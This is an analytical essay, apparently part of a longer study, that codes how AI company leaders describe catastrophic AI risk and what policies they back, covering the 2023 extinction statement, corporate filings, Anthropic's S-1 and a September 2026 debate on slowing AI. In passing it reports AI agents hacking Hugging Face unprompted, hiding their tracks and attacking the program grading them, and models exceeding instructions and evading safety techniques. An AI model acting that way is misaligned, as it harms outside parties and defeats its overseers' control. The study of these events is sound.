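| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Manageable | Said in April 2024 that the next year's models were nowhere near posing existential risks |
| Jeff Bezos | Chairman, Amazon | Manageable, close to dismissing | Said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save us than destroy us |
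| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon | Silent | Wrote only about benefits in his April 2024 shareholder letter |
| Tim Cook | Chief executive, Apple | Silent | Did not answer when asked about extinction in June 2023 |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Dismisses | Compared AI to a microwave oven in November 2023 and said he had never worried about it |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Dismisses | Told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous" |

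Of the twelve people, four warn of catastrophe, four call the risk manageable, two are silent and two dismiss it. These codes are provisional because they are based on one reading of a few statements per person. Two blind coders might well move a few people by one category.

Lovely wrote that the technology giants' leaders "generally dismiss the possibility of extinction entirely". That slightly overstates what they said from 2023 to 2025. The bluntest dismissals from Zuckerberg and Bezos date from 2016 and 2018. Lovely's main point still holds, because an executive who calls the risk manageable is not encouraging people to fear it. But there are fewer dismissals to explain than one would expect from the public argument.

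Bezos's statement is hard to code on its wording alone. He said that AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to hurt and destroy us, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. But Bezos gave no number and asked for no precautions, and in 2018 he had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, so it would be unreasonable to code him as warning.

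A coder could reasonably place Pichai one category higher. On *60 Minutes* in April 2023, he said AI's downside was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme then cut to a voice-over in which the interviewer said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. A coder working from the broadcast can't tell whether Pichai said so himself or the interviewer guessed. His answer to Fridman two years later was clearly about catastrophe, and a coder who gave more weight to "high" than to his faith in humanity would count him as warning.

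### Nadella's two answers

Nadella is a better test of the rules because he answered twice within a few months and seemed to contradict himself. In February 2023 an interviewer asked him whether AI going wrong in a way that meant "lights out for humanity" was a real concern. A reader transcribed the exchange in a comment under Lovely's article. Nadella said of runaway AI that "if it happens, it's a real problem", and that the way to deal with it was to make sure it never ran away, by starting with uses where humans were unquestionably in charge. That June he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and described a technology that might be bigger than the industrial revolution and bring abundance to eight billion people.

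Someone could quote what Microsoft said in February to show that it spreads fear, or what it said in June to show the opposite. Microsoft would be classified as "manageable" based on its most alarming statement, but as "dismisses" based on its most recent, if "not at all worried" means what it seems to.

The two statements are about different things, though. In February Nadella was asked about the end of humanity. In June he was talking about the arrival of AGI, which he expected to be wonderful. A person can look forward to AGI and still think that a runaway system would be a disaster. The February question was more direct, so "manageable" is the better main code, with a note that his statements range down to "dismisses". Coders who disagree about the June interview will still agree that neither answer is a warning, and that is the fact about him needed to test the broad version of the hype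 hypothesis.

### Who signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. Signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing counts as a catastrophe warning, since nobody would give global priority to a risk they thought negligible. The signature adds almost nothing to the policy column, because the statement doesn't propose any law, pause or licence.

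The statement has a great advantage over interviews for comparing companies, because everyone who signed it endorsed the same words. Each company's record follows.

- OpenAI: Altman signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist.
- Anthropic: Amodei signed.
- Google: Hassabis signed as head of Google DeepMind, but Pichai did not.
- Microsoft: Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, signed, but Nadella did not. Bill Gates also signed, but he had held no formal role at the company since 2020.
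- Meta: nobody in its senior leadership signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters at the time that it had asked many Meta employees.
- Amazon, Apple and Nvidia: none of the chief executives signed.
- xAI: Musk, who was setting the company up at the time, did not sign.

Musk's absence shows why a missing name can't count as a dismissal. He had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone on the list, and two months earlier he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. People fail to sign statements because nobody asked them, a lawyer objected, or they dislike the organisers. Meta's absence is somewhat more informative because the organisers did ask, and LeCun's remarks the following month suggest why at least one person there would have refused.

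Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned of the risk by signing, but the company's chief executive called it manageable in one interview and was "not at all worried" in the next. Hassabis and Pichai are similarly split at Google. The number of companies that warn therefore depends on whose statements are counted. Of the eight companies introduced at the start, which do not include Apple, three have a chief executive who warns, and five have at least one senior executive who does.

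With the invented probabilities from earlier, 0.7 if the broad version is true and 0.3 if it is false, three out of eight is evidence against the broad version by about 5.4 to 1, and five out of eight is evidence for it by the same ratio. The tester could get either result by choosing the coding rule after seeing the names.

A principled fix is to change the probabilities along with the rule. If a warning from any senior executive puts a company in the "warns" column, a large company will often end up there even when warnings bring it no benefit, because it has many executives and a fair number of people in the field are worried. The 0.3 would then have to go up, perhaps a long way, and the apparent support for the broad version would shrink. Using only the chief executive's words avoids most of this problem because every company has only one chief executive.

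### What companies write in official documents

Saeri and colleagues did the most thorough study of the third column. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. The team narrowed nearly 14,000 search results to 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model and human reviewers then checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. They counted any public statement that recognised a risk as existing or relevant, whether or not the company described a response.

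Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, at 41%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35%. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or self-copying that could enable mass harm, and 2% acknowledged misalignment, which is AI acting against the goals of the people who design or use it. Job losses and inequality formed a separate category, which 3% acknowledged.

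The 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI models matter most here. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, one more company acknowledging either risk would have raised its percentage by about eight points.

The two were IBM and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their statements are milder than the category's name suggests. In a 2024 safety framework, Google said it might need to add to the framework to protect against systems "acting adversarially against humans." IBM listed ways in which AI agents might act against human values, such as using deceptive tactics or choosing tools in a biased way. Google's sentence comes close to calling loss of control manageable. IBM's list describes software that behaves badly and would not count as a statement about catastrophe.

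The category for weapons and cyberattacks is also broader than it sounds. It includes both Microsoft's account of models that could help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure and PepsiCo's remark in its annual report that AI may help people write malware. The percentages therefore can't be used as they stand to measure catastrophe warnings. The underlying quotations are more useful, and Saeri and colleagues published a selection.

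Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, doesn't mention catastrophe in his letter to shareholders. But Amazon says in the safety framework for its most advanced models that AI which fully automates AI research could speed up the development of enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the rules above, the company's official documents count as calling the risk manageable. So staff at Amazon have thought about the subject in some detail.

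Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' documents with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. They found no reliable relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (the correlation was −0.16, with a plausible range of −0.54 to 0.28). If large companies used frightening risks to promote themselves, we would expect their published documents about AI to mention those risks, but they are mostly missing. This is some evidence against the broad version. It provides little evidence either way on the niche version, because the study covers only publicly listed companies and so excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the most likely to warn. The study also left out most interviews and speeches, along with the documents that developers publish about individual models, where much of their discussion of danger takes place.

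### Annual filings

American listed companies must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports for terms related to AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. Jaworski and Sutton found nearly the same rise in Britain, from 2.8% of annual reports in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. However, they judged the discussion of AI risk substantive in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports.

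Companies' filings give more space to legal and competitive risks from AI than to harms to society, so the tenfold rise in these numbers doesn't show that companies are ten times as worried about catastrophe. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages in filings from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms. On average, each filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks, and five on harms to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks. No filing in the sample disclosed dangerous AI capabilities.

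Meta, for example, wrote in its filing that there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", but the rest of the sentence is about whether AI will improve Meta's products and profits. Quoted alone, the first part could pass for a warning.

The law largely explains this. A 10-K has to cover the most significant risks to the company and its securities. Harm to everybody else belongs in it only if that harm would also hurt the company through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. Shareholders can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers include a great many. But a frank admission that a product is dangerous might help somebody else's lawsuit, so they keep the wording vague. In interviews, executives speak in their own words to customers, voters, recruits and rivals, and they can bring up extinction or avoid it as they like, so long as the interviewer lets them.

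Musk's case shows how much a company's filings can differ from its leader's public statements. Tesla was one of the ten technology firms whose 2024 filings Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read. That same year, Musk was telling audiences that AI might end humanity. A coder who used only filings would have found no mention of dangerous capabilities in Tesla's and missed the best-known warner in the industry. The difference isn't dishonest, since human extinction isn't a risk specific to Tesla. But it means a tester has to fill each column from the same kind of source for every company, and can't conclude that Anthropic is more alarmed than Microsoft by coding Anthropic from interviews and Microsoft from filings.

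### Anthropic's prospectus

The comparison lacked a legal filing from a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic's S-1 became available. An American company must file this form, which includes a section on risk factors, before selling shares to the public for the first time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's risk factors include the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It also wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

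Under the coding rules, this counts as a warning in the official-documents column. None of the ten large technology firms' annual filings contains anything like it. The wording was already in the plans for the prospectus in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

Several reporters measured the filing by the length of its risk section, which is a poor guide to how much it warns of catastrophe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had the second-longest section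 in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause a catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

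If he is right, that counts against the idea that the warnings are meant for investors. A prospectus is written mainly for investors, so a company that raised money by frightening people would have little reason to say less about danger there. This objection has limits, because companies don't use risk factors to sell themselves. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is closer to a pitch. Ortutay reported that they wrote in it that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded Anthropic in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. A believer in the hype hypothesis could fairly cite that sentence, which puts the power, the danger and the responsible builder side by side. But Anthropic has another reason to write this way, because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its legal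 purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued before the filing that talk of existential risk had carried little risk for Anthropic for years, and that a prospectus would be different because officers and directors sign it and banks back it. The legal exposure is real, but the filing still isn't a clean test of sincerity. Once Amodei had publicly given a 10% to 25% chance of disaster, omitting the subject would have been the legally dangerous choice, since any shareholder who lost money could have quoted him. The lawyers would have felt pressure to include extinction whether or not he meant what he said in interviews. A tester should therefore count the filing as a second measurement of Anthropic, not as a warning from another company.

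## September 2026: company leaders answer the same question in one month

The statements used for the 2023 to 2025 table span more than two years. Nadella made his less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and Pichai made his in June 2025, when AI was far more capable. If one sounds more worried than the other, the timing could be the reason. The occasions also differed, from television interviews to a letter to shareholders.

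In September 2026 Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development, and the leaders of most of the big AI companies took a position on it within nine days. They had all seen the same incidents over the summer, so differences between their answers are more likely to reflect differences between the people or their companies. Silence is also more informative than usual, because anyone running an AI company that month must have known about the proposal.

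The drawback is that the leaders could hear each other's answers. Altman and Musk replied on the day the plan came out, Nadella the day after and Zuckerberg two days after that, so later speakers may have been following earlier ones or reacting against them. The question also came from Amodei, a competitor who was about to list his company on the stock market, and a leader might have objected to him more than to his plan. A test of the hype hypothesis should therefore treat the answers as parts of one event and count fewer independent cases than leaders.

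### The summer's incidents and a resignation

*Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (Duprey, 2026) recounts how in July about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic disclosed the same month that some of its own models had acted beyond their instructions. Veiga adds that in early September the company reported blocking attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

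Then two former Anthropic safety researchers went public with their fears. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) quotes a former Anthropic researcher who feared that what the company was hurrying to develop "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That deadline is why Huang was soon talking about 2030.

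### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", appeared on Saturday 12 September. He mainly demanded that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He argued that the damage was small only because the agents weren't capable enough to do more. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

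He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
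3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

None of this would stop companies from training models. Amodei wanted them to take long enough to get alignment right, so that the models reliably pursue what their makers intend.

The essay narrowly qualifies as a catastrophe warning under the coding rules because Amodei listed bioterrorism and losing control of AI systems among the serious risks, and wrote that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Its most specific forecast is about money, and an internet-wide botnet is neither mass death nor a permanent loss of human control. The botnet forecast is also hard to check because it only describes what a swarm could do, so a year without such an attack would not refute it.

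Amodei's position on slowing AI had changed more than his view of the danger. In January, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. By June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. In September he wanted to slow down. He explained that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, whereas current ones are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That explains why a slowdown became more useful after 2023, but not why his position changed between January and September. The summer's events or the approaching share sale might explain that. A test that recorded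 only whether Amodei warned of danger would have missed the change.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree

Altman answered on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk replied only, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

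These replies are hard to code. Altman agreed with a policy and promised to carry out part of it, but his reply doesn't mention any danger. Musk endorsed the whole essay in three words, so a coder can give him the same codes as Amodei only by treating that reply as agreement with everything in a 3,800-word essay. That seems fair in Musk's case, since he has been saying similar things for over a decade. For Altman, it is better to leave the danger column blank for this reply than to fill it from his signature on the 2023 extinction statement, because the September answers are used to compare what each person said when faced with the same question.

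Altman's agreement is compatible with OpenAI's position in June, when the company wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Amodei's second step needs government support, and he wasn't proposing that Anthropic should decide how fast OpenAI could go.

Google's answer came from Hassabis, the head of its AI lab. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) lists him with Altman and Musk among those who backed the call to slow down, but does not quote him. His answer can therefore be coded in the policy column but not in the danger column. Pichai's words count as Google's under the chief executive rule, but there is no reply from him to code.

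### Microsoft moves away from the dismissers

In a post on Sunday 13 September, Nadella answered that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it was "helping humanity and under human control". According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he welcomed embedded evaluators and the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal". He also objected to leaving control to "a handful of entities" and wanted closed and open-source models to coexist.

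Nadella accepted only the first step clearly, although Amodei could have quoted most of this as support. "Deliberate pacing" might mean an agreed limit on progress or only that each company should work carefully, which is roughly what Zuckerberg and Huang soon said. A cautious coder would record Nadella as calling the risk manageable and supporting voluntary commitments, and note that he leans toward a slowdown.

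Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, went further the next day, calling the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot" and telling Reuters it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs" to make sure people have control of the technology. A warning shot implies that something worse may follow, and a call for coordination implies that each company's ordinary care won't be enough. Suleyman didn't say what might follow, so his statement falls just short of a catastrophe warning.

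He was introducing a draft code of conduct that would forbid Microsoft's own models from resisting correction or shutdown. Duprey reports that Microsoft had been working on the draft for five to six months. The company therefore started it before the July attack and long before Amodei's essay, so the draft is hard to explain as a hurried attempt to look as responsible as Anthropic.

On 10 October Nadella returned to the subject in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He wrote that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet companies are letting these systems take "mission-critical actions on our behalf". He wanted companies to treat models like employees who could do damage from inside, by limiting their access, recording what they do and keeping the controls out of the models' reach. According to a CNBC report quoted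 in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (Heer, 2026), his proposals also included an "emergency brake" for shutting a model down mid-task. In February 2023 Nadella's answer to runaway AI had been to start with uses in which humans were unquestionably in charge, but by October 2026 he was describing companies that had gone beyond those uses.

So Microsoft now fits the "manageable" code almost exactly, because Nadella set aside what he called "the hard problem of alignment" and presented the rest as engineering. It doesn't belong with the companies that warn of the danger, and it no longer belongs with those that dismiss it, if it ever did. The evidence that Microsoft dismissed the danger was mostly Nadella's remark in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI.

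His version of the danger also suits Microsoft's business. On an earnings call on 29 July, he used the Hugging Face attack to argue that customers should keep their data and controls separate from any one model, so that they can switch models when one goes wrong. Microsoft sells a platform with more than 11,000 models on it, and customers have more reason to buy it if they distrust every individual model than if they expect extinction. This is a plausible commercial motive for moderate worry, and anyone who looks for such motives only among people who warn of catastrophe would miss it.

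Heer also noticed that Nadella's October essay uses "super intelligence" where Nadella would once have written "artificial intelligence". Heer thinks he did it to please the Trump administration, which prefers the new term. Whatever the reason, the phrase in the essay describes products that companies already use. A keyword search for "superintelligence" will therefore find many more results in late 2026 than in 2023, and a coder who treats them as signs of alarm will mistake a change in vocabulary for a rise in alarm.

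### Zuckerberg and Huang object

Zuckerberg's post of Tuesday 15 September named no other company. He argued that customers will reject agents that ignore their wishes, which gives AI companies "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm and that each can set its own safe pace. He gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse agent for safety reasons, and said that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

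Zuckerberg's argument about customers is a reasonable answer to ordinary product failures, in which an agent annoys or harms the person using it. It doesn't address the events Amodei was writing about. When someone misuses a model to help make a weapon, the model is doing what its user asked. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim was an outside company, not the agents' user. Liability is supposed to cover harm to outsiders, but a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

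Still, Zuckerberg did not dismiss the danger. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his view that AI will be safer if companies use most of their computing power to serve people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". That partly agrees with Amodei's first concern. It also suits Meta, whose business is serving billions of people, but nearly everything the leaders said that month suited their own companies. His code remains "manageable", as in 2024.

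Huang spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, shortly after Amodei. He said that a company should pause if it finds its product isn't safe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. On 20 September CBS broadcast the interview in which he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and said he suspected that the people warning of it had "ulterior reasons".

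Huang's 0% covers only the years to 2030, so on that statement alone he would be coded as "manageable". A similar time limit was a reason to give Zuckerberg that code when he said in 2024 that the next year's models posed no existential risk. But Huang's other remarks had no time limit, and they put him under "dismisses". He told CBS that the industry's dire warnings were not grounded in "science", and Martindale quotes him as saying that the worries were "made up". Although he dismissed the idea that AI could end the world, he accepted that AI products can be unsafe. He called concerns about AI safety legitimate, as Hong reports, and said that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

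Huang said that those who warn are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" and are "actually not asking for more laws". Amodei's essay supports only the first claim. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a joint slowdown might well need an exemption, although Huang did not say which laws he meant. But Amodei was also asking for a new law, since he wanted governments to make outside evaluators compulsory.

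### Companies with no reply to code

The September record contains no reply from Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. It also contains none from Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, or from the leading Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Martindale reports that the Chinese authorities dismissed the fears as scaremongering, but this doesn't show what the companies think, especially as they may not feel free to contradict the government.

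The table should list these gaps as "no reply found" until someone has run the fixed search on each company in English, Chinese and French. Mistral and most of the Chinese labs are known for open weights, so their absence means that September's answers come mainly from American companies and, apart from Meta's, mostly from developers of closed models. The answers are therefore much more useful for comparing business models than release strategies.

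### Danger and policy in separate columns

The table codes each answer twice, using only what the speaker said in response to the September debate.

| Speaker | Date | Danger stated | Policy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September | Warns | Slowdown, with evaluators required by law |
| Altman, OpenAI | 12 September | Not stated in the reply | Slowdown, with voluntary evaluators |
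| Musk, xAI | 12 September | Warns, by endorsing Amodei | Slowdown, by endorsing Amodei |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By 14 September | No wording to code | Slowdown |
| Nadella, Microsoft | 13 September | Manageable | Voluntary commitments, leaning toward a slowdown |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | 14 September | Manageable, close to warning | Coordination among labs |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 15 September | Manageable | No new rules |
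| Huang, Nvidia | 15 and 20 September | Dismisses | No new rules |
| Jassy, Mistral, leading Chinese labs | None | No reply found | No reply found |

Nadella and Zuckerberg are coded the same way on danger, but Nadella welcomed outside evaluators while Zuckerberg saw no need for a common plan. Zuckerberg and Huang wanted the same policy, though only Huang dismissed the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Zuckerberg had aligned himself more closely with Huang, which is true of their positions on a slowdown but misleading about their views of the risk. Altman asked for almost as much as Amodei without describing any danger.

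Confusing the two columns can reverse the test's result. If Hassabis speaks for Google and Nadella's "deliberate pacing" counts, five of the eight companies introduced at the start had a leader who supported going more slowly. Only two chief executives, Amodei and Musk, gave or endorsed a catastrophe warning. With the same invented probabilities as before, five out of eight favours the broad version of the hype hypothesis by about 5 to 1, while two out of eight counts against it by about 30 to 1.

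The 30 to 1 ratio against the broad version of the hype hypothesis is much too strong. It counts Altman, Pichai and Jassy as having declined to warn, but one wrote a few lines about policy and there is no reply from the other two to classify. Without those three companies, two chief executives warn and three do not, and the ratio falls to about 2.3 to 1.

What Zuckerberg and Huang did is a better argument against the broad version. One defence of that version supposes that a rich company benefits from other people's warnings. If so, Meta and Nvidia should have kept quiet in September, when such warnings were already widely reported. Instead, their chief executives publicly argued that the warnings were wrong, which is hard to explain if they thought the warnings were good for their companies. This fits the niche version, since a warning that helps Anthropic could hurt Nvidia.

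Amodei's behaviour supports the niche version of the hype hypothesis less than one might expect. The worst incident of the summer had happened at his main rival, which gave a company selling itself on safety an ideal chance to criticise a competitor. At Dreamforce he said that it was tempting to attack a competitor as unsafe, but that the responsible thing was to "look at our own record". In the essay he asked every company to act as if the attack had been its own. This is some evidence that he was not mainly advertising, but it is weak, because modesty can also be good advertising and he made sure readers knew that Anthropic was committing to evaluators first. He also told the Dreamforce audience that, even if progress froze, companies were using only perhaps 5% or 10% of the value already available in AI, which an investor would have found reassuring.

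### The White House accord

On 17 September, five days after the essay, Dave Karpf asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing for a share sale while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to the head of such a company having so much power over the answer.

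President Trump gave a different answer on 29 September. After hosting several of the executives for lunch at the White House, he told reporters that "they understand that they have to self-police". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies would be "policing each other". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that he compared the document they signed to a constitution.

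The accord was titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to study the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the accord was voluntary but acknowledged that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

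The signatories were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Since Amodei and Huang both signed, signing doesn't distinguish people who fear catastrophe from people who dismiss it. The 2023 extinction statement had the opposite limitation, because it named the risk but proposed no policy. No one signed for Microsoft or Amazon, although *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Bezos attended the lunch. The two companies' absence is as hard to interpret as Musk's absence from the 2023 statement.

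A critic like Kayser-Bril would recognize this sequence, in which executives talk about the end of the world and governments respond with voluntary rules. The events of September fit that sequence, but not the motive such critics attribute to the executives. The accord weakened Amodei's first step by replacing resident evaluators with an auditor, and it left out the compulsion he had asked for. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is much closer to what Zuckerberg and Huang had wanted two weeks earlier than to anything in Amodei's essay. Amodei told reporters that day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

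## Testing the business model explanation

Amodei and Huang signed the same accord at the White House, but their companies earn money in very different ways. Lovely's argument against the hype hypothesis works only if such differences matter little. If the business model explanation is right, those differences determine who warns of catastrophe and who dismisses it.

### Where the money comes from

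| Company | What it mainly sells | Revenue from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to Claude, mostly to businesses | Practically all of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, and models for businesses | Practically all of $10 billion in the same quarter |
| Mistral | Models and related services for businesses | Most |
| xAI | Grok, advertising on the social network X, and computing capacity | Part |
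| Google | Advertising, then cloud computing | No separate figure; the whole cloud business brought in 24% of $127.6 billion in the same quarter |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | A minority |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | A minority |
| Meta | Advertising | Very little directly |
| Nvidia | Chips | Very little directly, though AI developers are its main market |

The labs' revenue totals are not quite comparable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's results, explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI gets about half its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. Anthropic gets around 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

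A single percentage for AI's share of Google's revenue can mislead. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $96.3 billion for the division that includes search and $30.7 billion for cloud computing, which covers much more than AI models. Google also earns money from AI indirectly through search, which Pichai said people use more because of AI. This test only requires knowing whether models are a company's main product.

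xAI is the hardest company to classify as a stand-alone lab or part of a larger business, because Musk's rocket company SpaceX now owns it. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash* describes AI as arguably the main source of future revenue in SpaceX's prospectus. A test could reasonably count xAI as a stand-alone lab for Musk's statements up to 2025 and as a doubtful case in 2026.

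### How warnings help or hurt each kind of company

A stand-alone lab needs investors to believe that its models will become enormously powerful. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, $69.8 billion is due within a year. These commitments make sense only if customers will soon buy far more than they do now, and a warning that AI could escape human control implies that it will be very capable.

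But a lab can attract investors by promising powerful AI without mentioning catastrophe. In June 2026 OpenAI promised everyone on Earth a personal AI that might transform life more than electricity or the car did. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, the company argued that society could make AI safe with the equivalent of seat belts and speed limits, as it had done with cars. The need to raise money therefore explains grand forecasts better than it explains catastrophe warnings.

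Being known for worrying about safety also has mixed effects on sales and hiring. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to recruit. But in June, the government imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models while the company was preparing to sell shares. In that dispute, officials were more worried than Anthropic, which had brushed off their concern that people could get around the model's safeguards.

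Diversified technology companies have less to gain from warnings and more existing business to protect. Alphabet, Google's parent, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, nearly three-quarters of it outside cloud computing. It can fund itself without talk of superintelligence, and a frightened public might support rules that also affect search or advertising.

Nvidia would lose orders in any slowdown, and Huang also thinks gloomy forecasts make it harder for the industry to hire. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports Huang's complaint that executives who predict huge job losses have a "God complex". If he and Semafor are both right, alarming talk helps Anthropic recruit but makes recruiting harder for other companies, which would be direct evidence against the premise that AI companies share incentives.

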